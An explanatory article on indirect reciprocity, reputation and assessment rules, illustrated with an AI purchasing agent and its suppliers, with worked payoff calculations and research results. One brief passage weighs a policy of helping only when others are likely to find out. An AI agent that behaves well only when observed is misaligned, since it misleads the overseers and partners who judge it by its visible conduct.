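# Agents Whose Treatment of You Depends on How You Treat Others

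## How treatment of one party becomes evidence for another

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, so that the reward for a kindness comes from a third party rather than the recipient. It depends on reputation, which is what others believe about an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, because of its past conduct.

Biologists took up the subject because people cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed that natural selection can favor helping those who have helped before, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Economists became interested in it through trade. Nowak and Sigmund note in their later review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), that one-off dealings between strangers have displaced many long relationships between neighbors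 and relatives. Online commerce in particular relies on reputation to make such dealings safe enough to attempt.

An agent that others are watching has a harder choice than one alone with its counterpart, because it has to weigh what an act brings now against how every onlooker will later respond to it.

### A purchasing agent and its audience

Companies already let AI agents negotiate contracts with their suppliers, as PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Suppose one such agent buys parts for a manufacturer. A small supplier has delivered an order and asks to be paid now instead of in sixty days, because otherwise it will have to borrow at a high interest rate. The contract allows the agent to refuse.

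The purchasing agent is the actor, and the small supplier it acts on is the recipient. The others are observers, third parties who learn of the act and may respond to it. Two other suppliers are in touch with the small one and may hear what happened. The manufacturer, the agent's client, can read the payment log. A rival manufacturer's purchasing agent, which buys from the same suppliers and sometimes shares freight with the first agent, also hears the gossip.

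Theorists simplify such situations to the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Let c be 1 and b be 3, so that early payment costs the purchasing agent 1 and saves the supplier 3. If the donor helps, the pair gains 2 in total; if it refuses, both stay at 0. If the two later swap roles and both help, each gains 2. A player that takes help and never gives it gains 3, while its partner loses 1. If the game is played once and nobody is watching, a donor that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to help. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) attributes the game's appeal to its simplicity, since leaving out repayment by the recipient isolates how an observer revises its opinion of the donor after seeing a single act.

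Help can be returned to the donor in two ways. In direct reciprocity, the recipient repays it. When the agent needs a rush order next quarter, the small supplier remembers the early payment and puts that order first. In indirect reciprocity, a different supplier, which has never sold to the agent, hears of the early payment and does the agent the same favor. A favor worth 3 to the agent is worth 3 whoever grants it, but the two kinds of reciprocity differ in what the others have to know. Nowak and Sigmund point out that suppliers could in principle keep buyers honest by withdrawing all favors from everyone after one bad experience. But that would hurt many innocent buyers, and would affect the guilty one only after many rounds. Directing the response at the right party requires a record, meaning information about an agent's past conduct that later partners can see.

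People respond to such records. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski had Swiss students play a version of the donation game in eight groups of ten. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4. The students played under pseudonyms, and each saw the receiver's earlier choices before deciding whether to give. The experimenters told them that the receiver would have no chance to repay them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that people are more inclined to help those who have helped others.

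Third-party punishment, by contrast, means giving something up to penalize someone for what they did to another. A supplier that denies a stingy buyer a favor saves itself 1, whereas a punisher might turn down a profitable order from the purchasing agent purely because of how the agent treated the small supplier. The same refusal would be self-protection if the supplier feared waiting sixty days for its own money. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) makes this distinction for wrongdoing in markets. Deliberate punishers bear a loss while everybody benefits, so each has a reason to leave the punishing to others. An observer that avoids a bad partner is protecting itself and needs no further motive.

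### Incentive and inference

An observer can have two different reasons for responding to an act. On the incentive reading, the observer rewards or penalizes the act so that the agent, or whoever sets its policy, finds good treatment worthwhile next time. On the inference reading, the observer takes the act as a sign of what the agent is like, and therefore of how it will treat the observer.

Economists have models both for when people expect an agent "to do something" and for when they believe it "to be something", a distinction Cabral (2005) draws in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*. He illustrates the first with a seller who can exert effort e to make a product worth 1 to a buyer, who cannot check its quality before paying. Buyers pay 1 as long as every past product has worked, and stop buying for good after a failure. A seller who cheats earns 1 once, while an honest seller earns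 1 − e every period, so a seller who cares enough about the future stays honest. This holds even with a new buyer each time, provided every buyer can see the history.

In that model, the buyers know the seller's costs and motives from the start, so they have nothing to learn about its character. They stop buying after a failure because the prospect of losing them makes cheating unprofitable for the seller. In Cabral's models of belief, by contrast, sellers differ, and a buyer doesn't know which kind it has met, so it updates its estimate after each sale. Cabral uses the word "reputation" only for these models, though most writers on indirect reciprocity use it for both kinds.

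The two readings often lead to the same response. A supplier that hears of an agent squeezing a small firm for no good reason has grounds both to penalize the agent and to avoid it. But the readings differ if the purchasing agent agreed to pay early and a fault at the bank delayed the money for sixty days. The delay isn't evidence against the agent, so a supplier choosing its customers should carry on as before. A penalty might still do some good by pushing the manufacturer to set up a second bank. The readings also differ if the manufacturer has replaced the agent that squeezed the supplier with a different AI model. The old agent's record is then poor evidence about the new one, but a penalty still affects the manufacturer, which chose both.

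Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested whether people separate the two in this way. One player, the Roller, divided 4 dollars with another, the Responder, by choosing and rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the Roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair die reversed those odds, so a Roller who meant well could still leave the Responder with nothing. Some Responders could then raise or lower the Roller's take by up to 2 dollars, at no cost to themselves. Others could only choose whether to keep the Roller for a second round or switch to a new one.

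Of the 31 Responders who could respond with money, 14 took account of which die the Roller had chosen, and 14 took account of how it landed. Of the 31 who could switch partners, 24 took account of the choice of die and only 8 of the result. Martin and Cushman explain that punishment serves to teach, which it can do even after an accident, whereas choosing a partner requires predicting how that person will behave, and intentions are a better guide to that than luck.

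The contrast is a little less clear than those counts suggest. Twelve of the 31 Responders with money to give or take acted the same way whatever had happened, most of them handing over the full 2 dollars. Without those twelve, the two groups differ in how much outcomes mattered, but when they are included, the statistically reliable difference is in how much intentions mattered. The Responders had also won or lost money themselves, so their behavior applies to uninvolved observers only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, but a supplier that has lost nothing may well care less about outcomes than these players did.

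Evidence from real markets favors the inference reading, at least for one kind of observer. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how the share prices of British firms responded when regulators announced that they had disciplined the firms. At the time, regulators normally announced a case only once, when it ended and the penalty was set, so the market's reaction is unusually easy to interpret. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. When it had hurt outsiders, as money laundering does, the share price did not react. Customers and investors seem to have been responding to the risk that the firm would do the same to them, because if they had been penalizing wrongdoing as such, harm to outsiders should also have lowered share prices.

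That result may not carry over to a small community. Iacobucci would least expect people to punish on others' behalf, at a loss to themselves, in large markets full of strangers. A dozen suppliers in one town who all know each other could behave quite differently.

For the purchasing agent, the finding suggests that the other suppliers will respond most strongly to a refusal, since they are in the same position as the small supplier. The client is not, and may be indifferent, but it may also react, because observers can generalize further than share prices suggest. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* starts from the person-centered approach in psychology, which holds that people making moral judgments care more about whether someone is a good person than about whether a particular act was right. A client that thinks this way might wonder whether an agent that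 squeezes a weak supplier whenever it can get away with it would also cut corners with its own employer.

Incentives also affect how much an act reveals. Iacobucci shows this for firms that face a legal fine, and his argument also applies to purchasing agents. In an example with invented numbers, early payment costs some agents 1 and costs others, whose clients are short of cash, 2.5. An agent with a good reputation earns 2 more in later business than one with a bad reputation, and an agent whose type suppliers can't identify earns 1 more than one with a bad reputation. With no other pressure, only the lower-cost agents pay early, since 2.5 is more than a good reputation is worth, and suppliers can tell the two types apart. If the trading platform fines slow payers 2, every agent pays early, because even 2.5 is less than the fine plus the 1 in later business that a slow payer would lose by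 revealing its type. Suppliers then get their money sooner but can no longer tell the two types apart.

An agent that paid late despite the fine would presumably look worse than before. But Iacobucci shows that a heavier fine can either increase or reduce how much a bad reputation hurts an agent overall, because the agents that pay on time then include some that do so only to avoid the fine. The same problem arises without laws. Nowak and Sigmund observe that players who help only to protect their own reputation can act exactly like true altruists. An observer that strongly rewards good conduct should therefore expect to learn less from it.

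### What the actor has to decide

An agent like this one does not really choose one payment at a time. Its designer gives it a policy, a rule that says what it does in each situation it may meet, and the policy then runs through thousands of orders. The problem is to choose the policy with the highest total of direct payoff and expected responses:

V(p) = D(p) + E[R₁(p)] + E[R₂(p)] + … + E[Rₙ(p)]

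D(p) is what the actor gains or loses from the dealings themselves under policy p, including anything that recipients later do in return. Each R is the value to the actor of one observer's response, and is negative if the response is a penalty. E marks an expected value, which allows for the chance that the observer never hears of the act.

Suppose an agent is choosing between always paying early when a supplier is short of cash and always refusing. Refusing draws no response, so its total is 0. Paying early costs 1, and the small supplier never gets a chance to repay. Each of the two other suppliers has an even chance of hearing about the early payment, and one that hears does the agent a favor worth 3 that it would otherwise have withheld. Together they add 3 in expectation. The client sees money leave sooner than it had to and trims the agent's spending authority, a loss of 0.5. Suppliers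 start asking the rival's agent for the same terms, so it stops sharing freight, a loss of 1. The total is −1 + 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so paying early wins. If each supplier's chance of hearing drops to one in three and every observer would still react the same way, the total is −0.5 and refusing wins.

A third policy would be to pay early only when other suppliers are likely to hear of it. An agent with this policy gets most of the rewards and avoids most of the cost when observers see only single acts. It does badly when an observer can read its instructions or compare its public dealings with its private ones.

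The two readings matter to the actor here too. After the fault at the bank, a good explanation may be enough to keep a supplier that is trying to learn what the agent is like, but a supplier that wants payments on time will be more impressed by the second bank account.

In the example, the suppliers like early payment and the rival's agent dislikes it. Observers could disagree in this way about any policy, since one could penalize agents for following it and reward them for departing from it, while another could do the opposite. No policy can therefore please every possible observer, so we have to ask which observers should count, and how much.

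## Find out what observers can see

An observer can respond to how the purchasing agent treats others only if it learns about that treatment, so deciding which observers count starts with finding out what each can see. Game theorists have worked out how much must be visible before an agent benefits from helping a stranger. Their results concern equilibria, which are sets of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if this holds after every history, including those in which an agent has misbehaved. This stricter condition matters because a threat to refuse help deters nobody if the agents who make it would lose by carrying it out.

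### When a public record makes helping pay

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a donation game in which each agent alternates between donor and recipient from round to round, and no two agents meet twice. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth γ now, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. γ can represent an agent's patience or the chance that there will be a next round.

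Suppose everyone can see everything that anyone has done. All donors help until somebody refuses (or "defects", in the language of game theory), and after that nobody helps again. An agent that starts as a donor and always helps earns

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses saves c now and gets nothing afterwards, so its total is 0. Helping is at least as good if γb − c is not negative, which means

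γ ≥ c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor γ must be at least one-third for helping to be no worse than refusing. Helping is worth about 8.9 at γ = 0.9 and −0.27 at γ = 0.25, so the less patient agent does better to refuse.

Nowak and Sigmund gave a matching condition for the case where donors see only some of what goes on. The chance q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation must exceed c/b. To see why, ignore discounting and let every agent be donor and recipient equally often. Donors give strangers the benefit of the doubt and turn away only those they know to have refused others. Over one turn in each role, an agent that helps pays c and receives b. An agent that never helps pays nothing, and still receives b whenever the donor doesn't know about it, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping wins if

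b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b

So with the same numbers, donors must recognize a bad recipient more than one time in three for helping to earn more than refusing. If they recognize one half the time, a helper earns 2 and a refuser 1.5. At a quarter of the time, the helper still earns 2, but the refuser earns 2.25.

Putting discounting back into this calculation gives γq ≥ c/b, so patience and visibility can partly substitute for each other. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs donors to know its reputation at least 37% of the time, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 needs at least 67%.

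Observers can learn about an act from the recipient's report. In another version of the game, Zhu and colleagues let only the donor and the recipient see what happened, and the recipient then broadcasts a message about it to everyone. If recipients report truthfully, the condition is again γ ≥ c/b. A recipient gains nothing by lying or telling the truth, because later donors will look only at what it gave. The result therefore relies on agents reporting honestly without an incentive to do so.

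Ending all help after one refusal hurts everybody. Zhu and colleagues also describe a milder rule, under which donors refuse only recipients who have refused before. Taken literally, this rule discourages donors from enforcing it, because a donor that turns away a known refuser becomes a refuser too, and later donors will turn it away. At γ = 0.9, helping the refuser and keeping a clean record is worth 8.9 to the donor, while refusing is worth 0, so the donor will help and the refuser goes unpunished. The rule works only if observers can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which requires knowing something about the recipient as well.

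### When nobody else finds out

Zhu and colleagues prove that if only the two parties see the act and nobody reports it, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of their game is for every donor to refuse every time, however patient the agents are. The recipient will never meet the donor again, so it can neither repay help nor retaliate, and nobody else knows what happened. So the donor's expected payoff from the next round onward, V, is the same whatever the donor does now. Helping is worth −c + γV and refusing is worth γV, so refusing is better by c in every round.

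Full visibility doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. If a trading platform will close after ten rounds, donors refuse in round ten because there is no later round in which a good record could help them. Donors in round nine know they will get nothing in round ten whatever they do, so a good record is worthless to them and they refuse as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first.

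Uncertainty about which round will be the last is enough to stop this. In *CoopEval*, a set of tests for ways of getting AI agents to cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) toss a weighted coin after each round to decide whether there will be another. A purchasing agent whose owner will retire it on a published date is in the same position as the donor in round ten, unless its successor inherits its record.

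### Cooperation without any records

The result for unseen acts seems to contradict a well-known result from *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), which showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience.

His model uses the prisoner's dilemma, here a donation game in which two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other. As when two agents swap roles, each gets 2 if both help, and if only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. Members of a fixed population meet at random, round after round, without recognizing each other. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out the policy that Kandori proposed, under which an agent helps as long as it has seen only mutual help in its own meetings, and after that never helps again. A refusal then spreads through the population. The victim refuses its next partner, who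 refuses the one after that, until the agent that started it meets others who no longer help.

In a community of four, for example, an agent that always helps earns 2 a round. If it starts refusing, it earns 3 in the first round and turns its partner into a refuser. There is a one-in-three chance that the same two meet again in the second round, in which case the agent earns nothing and refusal doesn't spread. Otherwise, it earns another 3 from a third agent while its first partner turns the fourth into a refuser, and nobody helps after that. At a discount factor of 0.5, refusing is worth 4.2 in total and helping is worth 4, so the threat of contagion isn't quite enough to deter refusal. If everyone had seen the first refusal and stopped helping at once, refusing would have been worth only 3. Helping and refusing are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.54 with contagion and one-third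 with a public record.

Larger communities need more patience, but not in proportion to their size. Wolitzky (2022) explains in the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first, so the time contagion takes to spread through the population rises only with the logarithm of population size. Still, for any given discount factor, agents do better by refusing to cooperate once the population is large enough.

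The two results differ because of who can meet whom. Kandori's population is finite and its members keep meeting, so the consequences of a refusal can reach the agent who refused through a chain of other agents. Zhu and colleagues' game never ends and its agents never meet the same partner twice, so it needs an infinite population. Wolitzky notes that in such a population, an agent is very unlikely to meet someone who met someone who met its victim soon enough for it to matter. A dozen suppliers in one town are closer to Kandori's case, and a worldwide online market is closer to Zhu and colleagues' case.

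Even in small communities, agents may not want to pass contagion on. An agent that meets its first refusal early will think that at most one other agent has started refusing, and it can slow the spread by continuing to help. Kandori's policy is credible only if an agent loses more by helping a refuser than it gains by slowing the spread, and Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

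Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. In the simplest version, everyone sees a random number after each round, and if it is above a cutoff, they all forget the past and go back to helping. Ellison sets the cutoff so that an agent in a healthy community is exactly indifferent between helping and starting an infection. Once others are already infected, one more infected agent makes less difference to the future, so refusing becomes the better choice and agents carry out the threat. Ellison also found a way to do without the random number and showed that cooperation survives small, independent mistakes.

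Contagion equilibria fail when some agents refuse no matter what. In the community of four, a single program that always refuses gets everybody refusing within two and a half rounds on average, and the refusals spread again after an amnesty. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, think any large population probably contains a few agents who don't respond sensibly to incentives, and they show that the contagion equilibria fail when such agents are present.

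Wolitzky reports a stronger result for anonymous communities. If each member has a fixed chance, however small, of being a committed defector, then in a large enough population every equilibrium gives an average payoff close to that of universal refusal, no matter how patient the members are. This is because an ordinary agent can imitate a committed defector. In a large population, 51 committed defectors are about as likely as 50, and the community can hardly react to the difference. The imitator gains by not helping and loses almost nothing later, so ordinary agents end up refusing too.

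Agents that recognize each other can sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity if the same pairs meet often. If they don't, recognition alone is not enough, but gossip can sustain cooperation if partners tell each other the standing of every other member, because the amount of information they exchange then grows with the population.

### How little a record can hold

In very large markets, strangers need a record of each other's past actions. The simplest record holds first-order information, meaning only what an agent did. Second-order information also includes the reputation of the agent it acted toward.

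First-order information can be enough in principle. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) presents an equilibrium with cooperation in which players see only their partners' past actions and are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the turn-taking donation game, donors could apply the same idea by looking only at what the recipient did on its last turn as donor. They always help if it helped, and help 63% of the time if it refused. With γ = 0.9, refusing saves a donor 1 now and lowers the discounted value of the help it expects in the next round by 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, which is also about 1. The donor therefore loses nothing by following the rule, whether that means helping or refusing.

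But an agent that is indifferent between helping and refusing has nothing to gain by following the rule. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result therefore fails if looking up a record costs anything at all. The agent won't pay even a tiny amount to find out which it is supposed to do, and if nobody looks at records, nobody has a reason to keep a good one. This is a practical objection for a purchasing agent that pays for every database query.

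A strict equilibrium, in which every agent does worse by departing from its policy, would be sturdier. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that in the donation game with first-order records, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to refuse. The record shows that an agent refused but not whom it refused, so refusing a good partner does the same damage to its reputation as refusing a bad one, and saves it the same amount, c. An agent that strictly prefers to help good partners must therefore strictly prefer to help bad ones too. But if no agent treats good and bad partners differently, a good record brings no benefit, so refusing is best.

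Other payoffs leave more room for a penalty that stops agents from defecting on cooperators but not on defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the donation game both equal c/(b − c), or one-half with the numbers used here. If l is larger than g, a penalty between the two outweighs the gain from defecting on a cooperator but not the loss from cooperating with a defector. Two sellers choosing between a high and a low price are in this position, since a seller that keeps its price high loses more when its rival undercuts it than it would gain by undercutting a rival whose price is high.

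Clark and colleagues work out exactly when this is enough. They assume that agents are long-lived and recording errors are rare, and they rule out equilibria in which two partners could both do better by coordinating differently. Nearly everyone can cooperate if l exceeds g when g is below 1, or if l exceeds g + g² when g is 1 or more. For example, when g = 0.5, any l above 0.5 is enough, but when g = 2, l must be more than 6.

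In the harder cases, where g is 1 or more, others shun an agent for good once its recorded defections reach a limit. An agent one defection short of the limit cooperates with everybody, including known defectors, because even a justified defection would get it shunned. This reduces the number of outcasts, which is necessary for any cooperation at all.

Clark and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, in which agents count a partner's recorded defections and stop cooperating for good once the count reaches a limit. This rule supports some cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l), and the share of cooperation it can support then lies between g and l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2, that share is between a half and two-thirds. The donation game fails this test as well, because g and l are both one-half and l/(1 + l) is one-third. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) also found, in *Robust Cooperation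 with First-Order Information*, that cooperation in strict equilibrium is impossible if agents can erase their records.

Most of these restrictions disappear if the record also shows what the partner did in each meeting. This lets observers excuse a defection against a defector, and Clark and colleagues show that cooperation is then possible in every prisoner's dilemma. Their real example of the simpler record is eBay, where users rate a trading partner without knowing how that partner's earlier partners behaved. Their example of the fuller record is Airbnb, where users can also look up the feedback that the partner left for others.

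In the one-sided donation game the recipient doesn't do anything, so the context has to come from its reputation, which observers may not know either. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that earlier models had allowed for donors who don't know a recipient's reputation, but had neglected that the observers who assign reputations may not know it.

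Showing observers less can make full cooperation possible in more cases. Heller and Mohlin study observers who see a few of an agent's past meetings in a population that includes some committed agents. If observers see what both sides did, full cooperation is possible only when g is less than (l + 1)/2. If they see only how the agent treated partners who cooperated, it is possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because agents can then defect against defectors without hurting their own reputation. Similarly, a platform that wants buyers to refuse to deal with dishonest suppliers might do well to leave those refusals out of the buyers' public records.

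### Visible records that nobody acts on

The most general of these results is a theorem that Tewolde and colleagues prove in CoopEval. It covers any one-off game with an equilibrium s* and another outcome a that gives every player more, so that uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for each player i. The players can obtain the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they play repeatedly with the same partner, play with changing partners whose records they see, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that attach payments to actions. The first two arrangements also require a high enough chance of another round. In the donation game where both sides can help, s* is mutual refusal, worth 0 to each player, and a is mutual help, worth 2 to each.

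When agents change partners, the theorem requires deep records, which show a partner's past meetings, the past meetings of the agents it met, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues obtain only an ordinary equilibrium when records show just the partner's own meetings. No agent gains by being the first to depart from that equilibrium, but the punishments that sustain it might not be worth carrying out. Deeper records let agents penalize those who fail to punish, such as an agent that helps everyone regardless of their record.

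The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but other equilibria remain. Tewolde and colleagues state that universal defection is still subgame perfect under all four arrangements, and Zhu and colleagues say the same of their game with gossip. If all donors ignore records, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back, whatever has happened before. So even if a community meets every condition on γ and q and has perfect records open to all, its members may still have no reason to help each other.

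Experiments suggest that this worry applies in practice. Of the four arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tested on language models, records raised cooperation the least. In *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) paid people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. They found that information about partners' past play may not improve cooperation by itself, and they estimate that some players always defected.

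So the designer of the purchasing agent can't tell from the platform's rules alone whether paying early will earn anything. How suppliers have treated other buyers is a better guide. If buyers known for paying late get their rush orders filled as quickly as buyers known for paying early, the suppliers can see the record but aren't using it, and the agent would be spending 1 on a reputation that doesn't benefit it.

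## Predict how observers will judge an act

Even suppliers that use the purchasing agent's record may disagree about how to judge it. Suppose the agent refuses early payment to a supplier that has cheated several other buyers. One observer may think the supplier deserved the refusal, while another notices only that the agent turned down a firm in need. Their judgments depend on their assessment rules, the rules they use to decide whether an act earns the agent a good or bad reputation.

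### Where assessment rules differ

Models of indirect reciprocity usually allow only two reputations, good and bad. An observer can consider the donor's action, the recipient's reputation, and the donor's previous reputation. Each has two possible values, which makes eight situations, and an assessment rule assigns the donor a new reputation in each.

| Donor was | Recipient was | Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning | Leading eight |
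|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Either |
| Bad | Bad | Helps | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Either |
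| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Either |

Under image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Under simple standing, a donor becomes bad only by refusing a good recipient. Under stern judging, a donor also becomes bad by helping a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor becomes bad whether it helps or refuses a bad recipient. The last column covers a family of eight rules that includes simple standing and stern judging, and "either" marks entries where those rules differ.

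All these rules judge acts toward good recipients the same way. An agent that pays a reputable supplier early can therefore expect approval from any observer that uses one of these rules, but the approval won't reveal which rule the observer uses. Past dealings with disreputable firms are more informative. If suppliers kept granting favors to a buyer that had refused to help a known cheat, they probably weren't using image scoring or shunning. If they also kept granting favors to a buyer that had helped the cheat, their behavior fits simple standing but not stern judging.

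### The defect of image scoring

Image scoring fails for the same reason as Zhu and colleagues' milder rule, because a donor that refuses to help a known refuser gets a bad reputation. It fails even if the donor can restore its reputation the next time it helps. In the turn-taking donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a donor that refuses saves 1 now but loses a favor worth 2.7 on its next turn as recipient. Donors therefore help known refusers, who lose nothing by having a bad reputation.

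The same thing happens in models of evolution, where agents copy whoever earns most. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), discriminators, which help only good recipients, get bad reputations by refusing to help defectors. Agents that help everybody never get bad reputations, so they earn more and become common. Agents that help nobody then exploit them and take over.

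Simple standing and stern judging both remove this defect, since a donor can refuse to help a known refuser, save 1 and remain good. However, both require observers to have second-order information, which includes the recipient's reputation.

### The leading eight

An assessment rule gives a verdict of good or bad in each of eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them for rules that maintain cooperation and keep out defectors even though agents sometimes make mistakes. They found eight, which theorists now call the leading eight. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) lists them side by side. The eight rules give the same verdict in five of the eight situations.

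Those five entries follow from what a cooperative community needs. A good donor that helps a good recipient must stay good, since nearly everyone does this nearly all the time. A good donor that refuses a good recipient must become bad, or refusing would carry no penalty. Somebody then has to refuse to help the refuser, so a good donor that refuses a bad recipient must stay good. An agent that got its bad name by accident needs a way to regain its good one, so a bad donor that helps a good recipient must become good. A bad donor that refuses a good recipient must stay bad, or it could regain its good name without helping anyone.

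The remaining entries are the verdicts on a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of verdicts works. Under simple standing, all three verdicts are "good". Under stern judging, the two acts of help are "bad" and the refusal is "good".

These entries can be set either way because they hardly affect agents' payoffs. Two of them apply only when both parties are bad, which almost never happens while mistakes are rare. The third applies when a good donor helps a bad recipient. The donor can keep its good name by refusing, so it has no reason to give up 1 unit of payoff to help, however observers would judge the help.

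A donor that meets a good recipient prefers to help if γ is greater than c/b, much the same condition as in the simplest case with a public record. Mistakes in acting or judging complicate the calculation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out exactly which rules are evolutionarily stable when agents make such mistakes. A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody follows it, a few newcomers with another policy can't spread.

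### One mistake among three firms

All of this assumes public assessment, in which everyone shares one opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that updates a donor's reputation after each act, and the whole population adopts the result. Under private assessment, each observer forms its own opinion, so two observers may disagree because they saw different acts or because one misread what it saw.

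Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, trade favors that cost 1 and are worth 3. All of them use stern judging and start with a good opinion of everyone. Birch helps Alder, but Cedar hears that Birch refused. Later Birch asks Cedar for a favor, and then Cedar asks Alder for one.

| What happens | Alder and Birch now believe | Cedar now believes |
|---|---|---|
| Birch helps Alder, and Cedar hears that it refused | All three are good | Birch is bad |
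| Cedar refuses Birch | Cedar is bad | Birch is bad |
| Alder refuses Cedar | Cedar is bad | Alder and Birch are bad |

Cedar thinks it was right to refuse Birch, because Birch looked bad to it. Alder and Birch know that Birch had done nothing wrong, so they think Cedar refused a good firm. When Alder refuses Cedar in turn, Birch approves and Cedar doesn't.

Before the mistake, any of the three firms would have helped either of the others. Afterwards only Alder and Birch help each other, so two of the six combinations of donor and recipient still lead to help. Accurate observation won't repair this. When Alder helps Birch, Cedar sees it help a firm Cedar considers bad, which is bad under stern judging, and when Cedar refuses to help Alder or Birch, they both see it turn away a firm they consider good.

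Cedar's judgment of Birch depends on the order of events. If Birch had helped Alder a second time before approaching Cedar, Cedar would have seen Birch help a good recipient and thought well of it again.

Simple standing recovers better from the same mistake. The same three steps follow, but the next time Birch helps Alder, Cedar counts that as good, because under simple standing helping is good whoever receives it. Cedar will then help Birch if asked, and the others will think well of Cedar again. The disagreement ends once Alder has helped somebody too.

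### Which rules survive private disagreement

Hilbe and colleagues tested all the leading eight in simulations where observers had private and unreliable information. Each population had 50 members, and a favor gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. An agent not involved in an act had a 90% chance of learning about it, and misread it 5% of the time. Each rule competed separately with two simple policies, always helping and always refusing. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, and very rarely, one switched to a random policy.

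Agents used four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, less than 1% of the time. Under these four, a bad donor becomes good when it refuses a bad recipient, so agents that never help anyone can regain a good reputation by refusing each other. In populations divided equally between the rule and the two simple policies, agents using the four rules judged between 31% and 50% of those who always refused to be good. Stern judging did worst, at 50%, which is no better than chance.

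Agents used another of the eight rules much more often, but under it they came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody. Two others lasted less than a third of the time, in a cycle much like the one that undoes image scoring. Populations settled on only one rule, which Hilbe and colleagues call consistent standing. Under this rule, exactly one action earns a donor a good reputation in each situation. Good donors must refuse to help bad recipients, and bad donors must help everyone. But the rule didn't maintain full cooperation, and rules that differ from it in a single entry may be able to displace it.

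Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, found a more hopeful result for simple standing. They used a mathematical model of a very large population to analyze all 16 rules that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. Donors help the recipients they think well of, and each observer independently gets its verdict wrong with probability e. For each rule, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether any of the other 15 could spread from a small minority.

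Stern judging fails this test however small e is. Let p be the share of observers who think well of the recipient. If the donor helps, the share who then think well of the donor is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

and if the donor refuses, it is

ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)

Subtracting one-half from the first expression gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½), and subtracting it from the second gives the same amount with the opposite sign. Either way, opinion of the donor is closer to an even split than opinion of the recipient was. With e = 0.05, 95% of observers approve of a donor that helps a universally liked recipient. If a second donor helps that donor, 90.5% approve of the second, and about 86% approve of a third donor that helps the second. In the long run, half the population thinks well of each agent, including agents that always refuse, so observers can no longer tell who deserves help.

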